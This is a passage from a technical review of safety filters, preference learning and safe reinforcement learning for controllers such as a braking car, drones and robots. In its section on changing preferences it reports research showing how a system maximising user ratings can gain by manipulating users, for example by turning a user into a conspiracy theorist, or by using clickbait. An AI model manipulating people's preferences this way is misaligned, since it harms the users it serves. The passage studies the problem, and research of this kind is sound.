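Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing the wall. They trained policies behind two kinds of filter, both with a learned fallback policy. The value-based filter looked up a learned V. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came safely to a near standstill.

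The comparison methods were the same algorithm without a filter, with each training episode ending at the first violation, and constrained policy optimisation. Each method was run five times per task, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The rollout-based filter prevented every violation. The value-based filter allowed some because of errors in V, but fewer than either comparison method. The filtered policies also earned at least as much reward as the others. On the circle task, the rollout-based filter led to the highest reward and the fastest learning, probably because the car spent its training time on useful driving.

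The zero count covers only the training of the driving policy, not the 2 million simulated steps for which Oh and colleagues had already trained the fallback. Each task had a single fixed reward, so the experiments do not test a change of preference. The value-based filter might have failed such a test, because its threshold depended on the reward. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds on each task and kept the one that gave the highest reward and the fewest violations.

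Zhang and colleagues tested the optimality claim more exactly in FAITH's simplest task, which resembles the braking car. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and has to stay between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2, so the preference conflicts with the limit. They could calculate the best safe controller, which scored −219.37. A policy trained behind a filter based on the exact solution scored −219.40, and one trained with FAITH's learned filter scored −220.64. Neither policy left the permitted range in any episode with a safe start.

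They also froze the learned filter and trained a new policy behind it. On the circle task, the new policy earned a reward of 18.46, compared with 19.20 for the original, again without a violation. This is close to what an engineer would do after a change of preference, except that the new policy was trained on the same reward function as the old one.

Other variants of FAITH were much less reliable. The training data normally include movements generated by a backup policy that tries only to stay safe. When Zhang and colleagues left these movements out of the training data for the point-on-a-line task, the average share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 84%, with large differences between runs. They suggest that the filter had to evaluate actions unlike those in its data. With a learned filter, a new preference could reduce safety in the same way, by taking the controller into states that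 the data hardly cover.

The learned filter also has its own penalty weight, which balances keeping corrections small against reducing predicted harm. At a quarter of the chosen weight, only 0.01% of episodes were safe. Designers still have to choose a penalty carefully, but it is now in the filter rather than the controller, and the user's preferences do not alter it there.

### When the policy has not learned to work with its filter

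The optimality claim applies only to policies trained with the filter in place. In FAITH's circle task, a policy trained without accounting for the filter scored 8.96, less than half the full method's 19.20.

One cause of such losses is chattering, the jitter that occurs when a controller keeps pushing against the boundary. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) measured it on a small real drone. The drone's controller commanded swings of 1.5 m to either side of a centre point, while the limit was 0.75 m. A standard predictive filter, which minimises only the immediate correction, left the drone oscillating by an average of 16.3 cm near the limit. A version that minimised corrections over the next ten steps reduced this to 3.6 cm. It made the flight smoother by intervening earlier and more often, in 194 of 497 steps instead of 76. This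 version does not suit a human pilot because it has to simulate the controller's next commands.

Chattering can threaten safety as well as comfort. A predictive filter relies on a model of the drone and a bound on the model's error, and engineers estimate both from test flights. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that rapid switching may produce behaviour the test flights did not include, so the real error could exceed the bound.

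A change of preference can make a car that used to drive smoothly start chattering. When the passenger prefers gentle driving, the car brakes early and the filter rarely intervenes. If the manufacturer then installs a policy that drives faster and was never trained with the filter, the car may reach the edge of its safe set at every obstacle.

The obvious remedy is to train with the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested this on a drone following figures of eight slightly larger than its limits allowed. In simulation, policies trained without the filter averaged a reward of 222.1 when run without it and 200.2 when run with it. Policies that trained with the filter, started every episode in a safe state and were penalized for each correction averaged 214.1 when run with it. On a real drone, the same training method raised the reward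 from 263.5 to 316.1. However, most of that gain did not require the filter during training, since a policy trained with only a penalty for breaking the limits earned 311.7.

In the simulation, training with the filter also let the drone reach a reward of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, although each step took five times as long to compute. For a controller that relearns on a real machine, the number of steps is likely to matter more than the computing time per step.

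Relearning can still stall because of action aliasing. Suppose a controller trained for a passenger in a hurry proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the filter makes the car coast, and a new passenger would prefer it to brake. Reducing the proposal to 1 m/s² moves it closer to braking, but the car still coasts and the reward stays the same, so an algorithm that learns by small adjustments gets no sign of progress.

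Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with a simulated drone in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. After 50 updates, the policy was still proposing unsafe actions, and the filter did not correct them to the best safe action. They also prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. The obstacle is therefore in the learning. The convergence claim does not remove it, because that claim relies on the assumption that the algorithm explores enough to leave the plateau.

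A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the correction, so that a proposal of 1 m/s² scores better than one of 2 m/s². Markgraf and colleagues note that this changes the objective. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues in effect reply that an optimal policy would never incur the penalty, since it could propose the safe action itself. That is right for a perfect filter and a perfect learner, but real policies tend to stay away from a heavily penalised boundary. In the simulated drone test, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 lowered the reward from 214.1 to 202.4, so the penalty in effect acted as a preference for caution that no user had expressed.

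### Certifying the policy instead of filtering it

A policy can also come to depend on its filter. The simulated drone policies that earned 214.1 with the filter averaged 31.2 without it. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, object that filters can hide that a policy has forgotten how to behave safely. Their method, SafeAdapt, needs no filter while the machine runs. It restricts the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the neural network that determine its actions.

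Engineers start with a safe policy and a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. They list every state that has an unsafe action, along with the safe actions in that state. An algorithm then looks for the largest box around the policy's current parameters, with a lower and an upper bound for each parameter, such that every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every listed state. Any learning algorithm may then update the policy, as long as it moves each parameter that leaves the box back to the nearest bound.

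To certify the box, the algorithm calculates the lowest total probability that any policy in it could give to the safe actions. If no state has more than M safe actions, a total above M/(M + 1) guarantees that the most probable action is safe. For example, suppose three of four actions are safe and their total probability is above 3/4. At least one of them must then have a probability above 1/4, while the unsafe action has less than 1/4.

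Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The agent learned one 4 × 4 map, adapted to another with different holes, and then returned to the first. They ran each method ten times.

| Method of adapting | Hazardous states of the first map with a safe choice | Runs that stayed safe on the first map | Success on the new map |
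|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 1 of 10 | 100% |
| Penalty on changing important parameters | 94% | 6 of 10 | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 10 of 10 | 100% |

On an 8 × 8 map, SafeAdapt was still safe in every hazardous state of the first map. However, its success rate on the new map fell to 88%, while the other methods reached 100%.

The guarantee covers only the hazards of the first task, so the agent could have fallen into a hole on the new map without violating it. A change of preference alone would suit SafeAdapt better, since the holes would not move and the labels do not depend on the reward. But if the policy receives the user's current weights as an input, the engineers would have to list the hazardous states for every setting of the weights, because the certificate covers only listed inputs.

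SafeAdapt also needs a finite number of states and a policy that always takes its most probable action. Its labels cover only the next step, so at a gap of 11.5 m they would mark no action as unsafe for the braking car, even though it is already too late to stop in time. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield, which would solve this problem. They also warn that the box may contain no policy that does the new task well. After a large change of preference, the user might be left indefinitely with a safe controller that performs poorly, whereas a perfect filter leaves every safe policy available.

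## How does the controller find out what the user wants now?

A filter can leave every safe policy available, but the controller still has to work out which one the user would choose. Asking for weights rarely helps, because few people know whether to give comfort a weight of 0.3 or 0.4. Many methods learn from comparisons instead, since most people can say which of two rides they liked better.

### Learning from comparisons

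The usual model of such answers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each ride a score r and assumes that the user prefers ride A to ride B with probability

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two options have equal scores, the predicted probability that the user chooses either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring option to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The score is often a weighted sum of measurable features, and the controller learns by adjusting the weights to make the user's actual answers more probable.

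For example, the gentle approach from 40 m takes 7.6 seconds and brakes at 1.3 m/s², while the fast one takes 4.8 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². If the score is minus the weighted sum of time and braking, with both weights at 0.5, the gentle approach scores −4.45 and the fast one −4.90. The model's predicted probability that the passenger will choose the gentle approach is therefore 61%.

The passenger chooses the fast approach. A gradient step then moves each weight by the learning rate, times the probability the model gave to the other approach, times the difference in that feature. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on time rises by 0.1 × 0.61 × 2.8 = 0.17, to 0.67. The weight on braking falls by 0.1 × 0.61 × 3.7 = 0.23, to 0.27. The model now gives the fast approach a probability of 70%, up from 39%. If the model had given the fast approach 99% before the choice, the same answer would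 have moved the weights only about a sixtieth as far.

A few comparisons can therefore correct the controller after the user changes their mind. But the model also assigns scores to rides unlike any that the user has compared, including dangerous ones. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, using a simulated approach to a stop sign. They trained a Bradley–Terry model on one participant's answers about 50 pairs of rides that all obeyed the traffic rules. They then gave it 100 pairs in which one ride obeyed the rules and the other broke them. The model favoured the lawful ride in only 40% of the pairs. A support vector machine, another standard method, favoured it in 31%.

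Adding 50 pairs with a rule-breaking ride to the training data raised the figures to 87% and 100%. But even a perfect score on a test does not rule out a mistake on the next pair, and realistic examples of dangerous driving are hard to collect.

### Weights that cannot outvote a rule

Karagulle and colleagues avoid the problem by building the score from the traffic rule. They write the rule in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed. Each ride has a robustness, a number that is positive if the ride obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. For a rule that must always hold, the robustness is the smallest margin at any moment. For two rules joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two robustness values.

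The weighted version multiplies each margin by a positive weight before taking the minimum, and the method learns these weights from comparisons. For example, the braking car might have to always keep its 2 m clearance and always stay below 15 m/s.

| Ride | Smallest spare clearance | Smallest spare speed | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, stops close | 1 m | 4 m/s | 1 | 0.8 |
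| Fast, stops far back | 3 m | 2 m/s | 2 | 0.4 |
| Slowest, stops too close | −0.5 m | 6 m/s | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Changing one weight reverses the order of the two lawful rides. The third ride cannot score above either of them with any positive weights, because a negative number times a positive one is still negative. If a user says they prefer a rolling stop, the method cannot fit that answer and looks for weights that match as many of the other answers as possible.

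The stop-sign rule requires a speed of exactly zero, so no ride can have a positive robustness, and every lawful ride scores zero whatever the weights. Karagulle and colleagues therefore replaced the equality with an indicator that is plus infinity when the car has stopped and minus infinity when it has not. The rest of the rule then determines the ranking of lawful rides.

This restriction did little to reduce accuracy. Eight participants each compared 50 pairs of lawful rides in two scenarios, and the researchers trained on 35 pairs and tested on the other 15. The simplest version of their method drew 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best. It predicted 77.0% of the test answers at the stop sign and 91.4% at a pedestrian crossing, compared with 75.7% and 88.4% for Bradley–Terry. Predictions were worse for participants who answered repeated questions inconsistently.

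The guarantee covers only the ranking of rides. If every ride on offer breaks the rule, the method will still rank one of them first. Karagulle and colleagues had not yet built a controller from the learned formula. Such a controller would also need a safe set to keep a lawful ride possible.

### When preferences reach into the safety margin

*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) uses a user's preferences to adjust the safety filter itself. A four-legged robot had to walk between obstacles it located by camera. Its barrier filter had four adjustable parameters. One set how fast the robot could use up its safety margin, another set the allowance for imperfect tracking of commands, and the other two set the allowance for errors in the obstacles' measured positions.

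A theorem guarantees a degree of safety if the two measurement parameters are at least as large as certain worst-case values. But when the parameters were set to estimates of those values, the simulated robot stopped making progress towards its goal. Cosner and colleagues therefore let a user choose the parameters with the help of the SA-LineCoSpar algorithm.

In each round, the robot walks the course with three different settings. The user says which walks they prefer and labels each "safe" or "unsafe". The algorithm models the preferences with the same S-shaped curve as Bradley–Terry, and estimates how much the user would like each setting and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws new settings near a random line through the best one so far, skipping any whose estimated value, minus half a standard deviation, falls below the threshold for "safe". This makes unsafe settings rarer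 but does not exclude them.

The user went through 30 rounds in simulation, plus 7 indoors and 3 outdoors, for a total of 120 walks. The settings for these walks came from a grid of 13,310 possibilities. The robot learned to pass between the obstacles, with what Cosner and colleagues call "only minor safety violations" in simulation.

The user gave up much of the theoretical protection. One measurement parameter had an estimated worst-case value of 0.485, but the user preferred 0.015 in simulation. The user could not have chosen the worst-case value, because the search range ended at 0.05. The user also reduced the allowance for tracking errors. According to the theorem, a tracking error of size δ can take the robot past the edge of its safe set by up to δ²/(4φα), where φ is the tracking allowance and α is the rate at which the margin may shrink. The user chose φ = 0.6 and α = 4 indoors,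 and φ = 0.1 and α = 5 outdoors, so the same tracking error could take the robot almost five times as far past the edge outdoors.

This may be a reasonable trade-off for a robot that walks at 0.3 m/s or less, and Cosner and colleagues assume that an unsafe setting is undesirable but not catastrophic. The same procedure would be riskier in the braking car. Suppose the filter brakes a metre early in case its measurement of the gap is a tenth of a second old. A passenger who dislikes early braking could tune that metre away, and the choice would seem right on every ride with a fresh measurement. Comparing ordinary rides reveals little about a margin that rarely matters.

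### Policies that take the preference as an input

Knowing the new weights does not help much if the controller then has to relearn how to drive. A preference-conditioned policy avoids this relearning by taking the weights as an input. It learns π(a|s,ω), the probability of action a in state s given the weight vector ω, rather than π(a|s). During training, the algorithm tries many weight vectors and learns a separate value for each objective.

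For example, suppose that from the car's present state, coasting is worth 8 for speed and 2 for comfort, and light braking is worth 4 and 9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, coasting wins by 6.2 to 5.5. With equal weights, braking wins by 6.5 to 5. The passenger can move a slider and the next action will reflect it, with no further training. (In a full method the values depend on the weights too, since they include the effects of later actions.)

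The method in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also doesn't use the slider. It receives a few examples of the desired behaviour and searches for the weights ω that best explain them. Weights score well if, under them, the policy would probably have taken the demonstrated actions and its value estimates agree with the outcomes. The method updates only its estimate of ω and leaves the policy unchanged.

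Such a policy can run behind a safety filter like any other, but training it requires data. Collecting that data is dangerous if the controller has to explore before anyone knows which actions are safe.

### Exploring once, for any later preference

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents PF-CSTRL, an algorithm that first explores without a given preference, using only policies that meet a limit on expected cost. It can then use the stored data to compute a policy for any preference, without running the machine again.

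In the exploration stage, the algorithm earns a reward for uncertainty, which is large for state–action pairs it has rarely visited and so leads it to explore them. Before each episode, it estimates the highest expected cost that its candidate policy could have, given the data so far. If this estimate exceeds the threshold, the algorithm sometimes runs a policy already known to be safe instead.

Suppose the threshold is 5, the known policy has an expected cost of 2, and the pessimistic estimate for the candidate is 8. The algorithm runs the known policy with probability (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5 and the candidate otherwise. The expected cost is then at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. As data accumulate, the pessimistic estimates fall and the algorithm runs the known policy less often.

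In the planning stage, the user supplies a weight for each objective. The algorithm compares each objective with the best value that any safe policy could achieve for it and multiplies the shortfall by the weight. It then minimises a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall, rather than maximising a weighted sum of the objectives. Li and colleagues prove that this approach can reach every safe trade-off in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

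With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy falls short of the best safe one by at most

Õ( φH⁴S²√(A/T) + H/√K + H²/(μK) + μ/K ), with φ = d²/(τ − γ)²

Here T is the number of exploration episodes, K is the number of planning iterations, H is the number of steps in an episode, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The smoothing parameter is μ, the cost threshold is τ, and the expected cost of the known safe policy is γ. The limit covers d steps, where d is either 1 or H. If there are several limits, φ is the largest value across them. The Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors.

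The terms with K shrink with more computing, so the term with T is the one that matters on a real machine. Halving that term takes four times as many episodes. Halving the slack τ − γ quadruples φ, so keeping the same error takes 16 times as many episodes. The bound is useful as a guide to scaling but not as a training schedule, because taken at face value, it means that an ordinary small problem with 20 steps, 100 states, 3 actions, a one-step limit and a slack of 0.5 would need about 10²⁰ episodes before the term with T fell below 1.

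The algorithm also needs to start with a strictly safe policy and its costs. Li and colleagues suggest that a cautious rule-based driver could serve as this policy. If the policy's costs are unknown, the algorithm can estimate them by running the policy repeatedly, still without exceeding the threshold. If no safe policy is known, the algorithm has to find one and may exceed the threshold along the way, though the total violation has a fixed bound.

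Li and colleagues call their result "zero constraint violation", but the constraint limits expected cost. In the example above, half the episodes may follow a policy with an expected cost of 8, as long as the other half cost less. The version with a limit for each step also restricts an average over episodes. The guarantee would be hard only if the threshold were exactly zero, which the method rules out because the known policy must cost strictly less than the threshold. A very low threshold would still make failures rare, but it leaves little slack, and reducing the slack from 0.5 to 0.01 multiplies the number of episodes in the bound by about 6 million.

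### Following a preference that drifts

PF-CSTRL relies on the user to state each new preference. Bui and Huynh (2026) instead assume that preferences drift and that the controller receives only an unreliable signal of them. Their method, BECON, also tracks a drifting budget, the expected cost that the user will accept at each step.

BECON feeds the last L steps into a neural network, which estimates the current weights and budget and how uncertain those estimates are. It then blends the estimates with the latest signal, giving an estimate a smaller share the more uncertain it is. If the signal puts the weight on speed at 0.4, the network estimates 0.8, and the estimate's share is a quarter, the controller uses 0.5. On one simulated running task with drifting preferences, the controller scored 6.94 per step when the estimate's share was capped at a quarter, but only 1.66 when the share could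 rise to 100%.

A longer history averages out more noise but contains more outdated information. Bui and Huynh assume that with a constant preference the error would be at most A/√L, where A measures how noisy the evidence is. At a drift rate ρ, each step replaces a share ρ of the old weights with new ones. Two vectors of weights that each sum to 1 are at most √2 apart, so the preference moves by at most √2ρ per step. Evidence that is ℓ steps old is therefore wrong by at most ℓ√2ρ. Averaging this over ℓ = 1 to L and adding the noise gives

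error ≤ A/√L + √2ρ(L + 1)/2

The first term falls as L grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length, L = (A/(√2ρ))^(2/3).

| Drift rate ρ | Best history for A = 1 | Error from noise | Error from staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 79 steps | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 17 steps | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

At ten decisions per second, the controller should look back about 8 seconds in the first case and less than 2 in the second. Even with the best history length, drift ten times as fast roughly doubles the error. In experiments with a drift rate of 0.25, the formula gives a history of 2 steps for A = 1, and histories of 2 to 8 steps earned the most reward. The agreement is only rough, because A was unknown and the preferences changed only every 50 steps.

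The derivation also assumes that the history is informative. In Bui and Huynh's model, each objective's reward and the cost depend only on the state and the action. The series of noisy signals is therefore the only evidence of what the user wants, although Bui and Huynh also treat patterns in rewards and costs as indirect evidence. BECON in effect learns to smooth the noisy signals. It would have little evidence of what a passenger wants if the passenger never touched the comfort setting.

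BECON received more reward than three other methods on all eight simulated tasks when preferences drifted. The lead was large for a humanoid robot (4.45 per step against 3.37 for the next best) and tiny for a building's heating and cooling (7.08 against 7.03).

BECON also had no budget violations in these tests, but the other methods had none in 21 of 24 cases, and their worst rate was 0.24%. The budget was easy to keep. It limited the energy of the actions, which was scaled to be at most 0.01 on tasks with actions between −1 and 1. The budget varied between 0.005 and 0.020, so for much of that range no action on those tasks could exceed it. In a harder, separate test with fixed, tight budgets, the building controller trained with a rival method, COLA, always exceeded the limit at a budget of 0.005, while BECON never did.

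Neither test involves anything like a collision. BECON enforces its budget through a learned penalty on the predicted cost, and Bui and Huynh do not promise a hard limit. If the true budget is 0.005 and the blended estimate is 0.008, the penalty does not discourage a cost of 0.007. Such errors are tolerable for energy use. If a car inferred its required clearance the same way, any overestimate of how close the passenger was willing to go would reduce the pedestrian's 2 m clearance.

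### May the controller change what the user wants?

BECON's drift model draws each new preference from a fixed distribution, so the controller's actions cannot affect what the user prefers. Real users, however, may get used to what the controller does. A passenger who finds hard braking unpleasant in the first week may not mind it by the tenth, so a controller that maximises satisfaction over the whole period could gain by braking hard until the passenger gets used to it.

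*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models changing preferences with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with an added variable θ for the user's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a changes both the state of the world s and θ, according to a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good under one state of mind and bad under another.

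In one example, a system can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. In his natural state, Bob rates seeing one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the system shows him one at every step, the sum of the ratings he gives is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises this sum and plans more than two steps ahead therefore does best by converting Bob and keeping him converted.

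Using Bob's initial preferences throughout prevents that but can cause other harm. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under those preferences keeps him one, and pulls him back if he changes his mind. Serving fixed preferences can even lead people away from those preferences. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him unhappy.

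Changing the planning horizon doesn't reliably remove the incentive to influence the user either. For a simple class of these processes with two reward functions, Carroll and colleagues prove that influence becomes optimal at a long enough horizon if the user's average rating afterwards would be higher than any achievable without influence. A short horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, it favors clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and reduces trust only later.

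Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the system should maximise.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The user at the start | Can lock preferences in, or make the later user miserable |
| The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
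| The user at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| The user at each moment, planning one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and lowers performance |
| One chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences the user could come to have, none worse off than under inaction | May also leave only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last definition themselves. It permits influence when every possible version of the user would approve, as with a good teacher. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. But inaction is hard to define for a moving car, since a car that does nothing coasts into the obstacle. Engineers would have to pick a default way of driving as the comparison. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct objective, but note that people help one another acceptably without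 one.

Later work mostly accepts this diagnosis but disagrees about how to respond. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two reasons preferences change. If a passenger has learned that fast driving makes them carsick, the controller can aim for what they would want once informed. If their values have changed, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so this target does not determine which preferences the controller should follow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns against simply keeping the old preferences, because a system tied to them fits its surroundings less and less as those surroundings change.

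Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences instead of looking for the right preferences to satisfy. They want changes in a person's values to be coherent, free of manipulation, and approved by the person on reflection. They cite decades of psychological evidence that people form preferences while making choices. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A controller that uses pairwise comparisons, such as asking which of two rides was better, may therefore help shape the answer.

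This approach still needs a standard for acceptable influence. A later version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) itself notes that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count. Kanwal and Tran's criteria are a start, but a test such as "approval on reflection" is much harder to turn into a controller constraint than a distance in metres.

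For the braking car, how much harm such influence can do depends on what the passenger's preferences control. If they affect only the choice among safe actions, a passenger who has got used to the car's hard braking may get a worse ride, but the car will still stop 2 m short. If the passenger can also adjust the filter's allowance for error, as the user of the four-legged robot could, a controller that gets them used to close approaches may end up with a smaller safety margin.

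## How do people tell a machine what counts as unsafe?

A safety filter starts from a failure set that someone has already defined. For the braking car, one number defines it, the 2 m clearance. A household robot may have to keep off an expensive rug or away from spilled coffee, and its manufacturer cannot list such things in advance. The person who knows about the rug usually cannot program, so researchers have tried other ways to convey a limit, including sentences, photographs and pushes on a robot's arm. Each needs a procedure that turns this input into a set of forbidden states, and the filter keeps the machine out of those states only.

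### Formulas

The most exact way to state a limit is as a formula in temporal logic. As *A Signal Temporal Logic Planner for Ergonomic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) points out, a single formula can describe a whole mission for several vehicles, including the order of their tasks and the obstacles they must avoid.

A formula has only one meaning, which may not be the one its writer intended. Suppose an engineer tries to express the clearance rule as "the gap is at least 2 m until the car has stopped". This formula requires nothing once the car has stopped, so a car that halts 3 m from the obstacle and then rolls forward to 1 m satisfies it. The engineer should have written "always, the gap is at least 2 m".

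*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that much work on temporal logic assumes its users understand it, and that hardly anyone had checked. *STL* (2023) gave 62 adults a task that resembles a safety engineer's job, which was to judge whether a given specification would always produce plans that won a game of capture the flag. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols, and participants had to consider every plan a specification allowed, including plans nobody intended, to answer correctly.

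Safety rules for people are usually written in ordinary language. *LabGuard* (2026) uses a learned model to translate laboratory rules, such as which chemicals must stay apart, into specifications that a program can check. The program compares each action a robot proposes with the current state of the laboratory, then allows, modifies or blocks the action. This check is as exact as it would be for any other specification, but it relies on the model's translation.

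### Sentences that mark a region on a map

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a person tell a wheeled robot what to avoid, such as the area surrounded by caution tape. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, finds the tape in the camera image and draws a box around it. The camera also measures distance, so the software can project the box onto the floor. The software then adds this area to the failure set, along with the walls the robot has already mapped, and recomputes the safe set. Instructions can only add to the failure set, so a badly worded one cannot remove a wall from it.

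The wording affects the size of the forbidden region. In a simulated home gym, "floor mat and weights" produced a region 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room. The undersized region is more dangerous because at least 17% of the true forbidden area was missing from the map. In a simulated hallway with a rug, every wording produced a region close to the true size.

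Santos and colleagues then compared robots with and without the language input, and with and without a safety filter. Only the robot with language input and a filter avoided the walls and the forbidden area in the two simulated scenes. A robot whose planner knew about the forbidden area but had no filter collided in the gym and drove over the rug in the hallway. The filter was in control 24% of the time in the gym and 62% in the hallway. On a real robot, going around the caution tape took 26 seconds, while driving straight through took 18. The language input also has to arrive early enough, since recomputing the safe set took 3 seconds in one test.

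The guarantee applies to the regions on the map, but the vision-language model may draw its box around the wrong thing. Santos and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### Photographs of the forbidden outcome

Some unsafe outcomes are easier to show than to describe. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm sweeps chocolates across a table, and the user supplies a photograph of the chocolates somewhere they must not go.

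The method uses a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after an action. A second network rates how similar two lists are. A state counts as a failure if its similarity to the photograph exceeds a threshold. During training, the filter treats random images from its data as forbidden outcomes, so it can later accept a new photograph without retraining.

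Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, sets the threshold. People first label pairs of images as showing the same failure or not. The program then ranks the matching pairs by similarity and chooses a threshold that nearly all of them pass. With 99 matching pairs and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the threshold would admit the 90 most similar pairs. A new matching pair from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of passing.

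Changing the labels can change the size of the forbidden region without retraining. In a simulated driving task, Agrawal and colleagues counted two images as matching if the car's positions were within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of each other. The car then stayed an average of at least 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m from the forbidden position, respectively.

The statistical guarantee covers only the similarity measure. The filter also needs a learned value function, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that its errors are small. They started the simulated car from 250 states in which it could still avoid the forbidden region, and it succeeded in 92.4% of cases. With a filter trained for one fixed region, the success rate was 90.8%, so accepting any photograph did not reduce safety, but neither filter provides a hard guarantee.

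A photograph also doesn't show which of its features is unacceptable. The engineers decided this for the sweeping task by basing similarity on where the objects were, so a user who objected to the chocolates being unwrapped could not have conveyed that with any photograph.

### One filter for many sentences

Some failures, such as spilling a drink or toppling a stack, cannot be marked as a region on the floor. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, therefore feed a sentence such as "avoid the milk box" directly into the safety filter. A pretrained robot model combines the sentence, the camera images and the arm's position into one list of numbers. A learned value function uses this list to estimate whether the proposed action will lead to a failure, so the same scene can be safe under one sentence and unsafe under another.

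They tested the filter on 50 simulated scenes per task, with a controller that ignored the sentence.

| Task | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block past obstacles | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wipe a table around obstacles | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

The filter responded to the words. In block-moving scenes with one forbidden and one permitted object, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs when steered towards it, and reached the permitted one in 74%. With objects absent from the training data, the collision rate for the forbidden object rose to 52%. Poor vision explains only part of the problem, because a version that received exact positions from the simulator still collided in 46% and 48% of scenes on the two tasks.

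Training such a filter requires a way to label failures. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models to judge 250 images that showed a failure and 250 that did not. The most accurate overall, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% but also wrongly flagged 64.4% of the safe images. Two models never reported a failure. Newer models may do better. For their own filter, Tabbara and colleagues used exact distances from the simulator instead, and they say the filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey the sentence.

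### Corrections that show only a direction

People who cannot describe a limit may still notice when a robot is about to break it. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns the limit from the direction of a person's corrections, such as "left" or "up", and ignores how hard the person pushes.

With a single unknown, the method works like a guessing game. Suppose a car has to find the clearance its passenger wants, which is somewhere between 0 and 8 m. It tries 4 m and the passenger brakes, so the clearance must be more than 4 m. It tries 6 m and the passenger accelerates, so the clearance must be less than 6 m. Each correction halves the range, so four corrections narrow it to half a metre.

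Xie and colleagues extend this to several unknowns. Their controller plans its motion subject to a limit g(ξ) ≤ 0, where ξ is the planned motion and g is a sum of features with unknown weights. At first, the weights can lie anywhere in a box, and the controller uses a point near the box's centre. The method assumes that a correction points, on average, towards a motion that is better for the task and the person's true limit combined, so it discards all weights under which the correction would point towards a worse one. It also assumes that people step in before the robot breaks the limit, so it discards weights under which the planned motion was already unsafe.

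With r weights, each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume. If the acceptable weights include a ball of radius ρ, the controller finds acceptable weights within

K = ⌈ ln(τρʳ/V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r) ⌉

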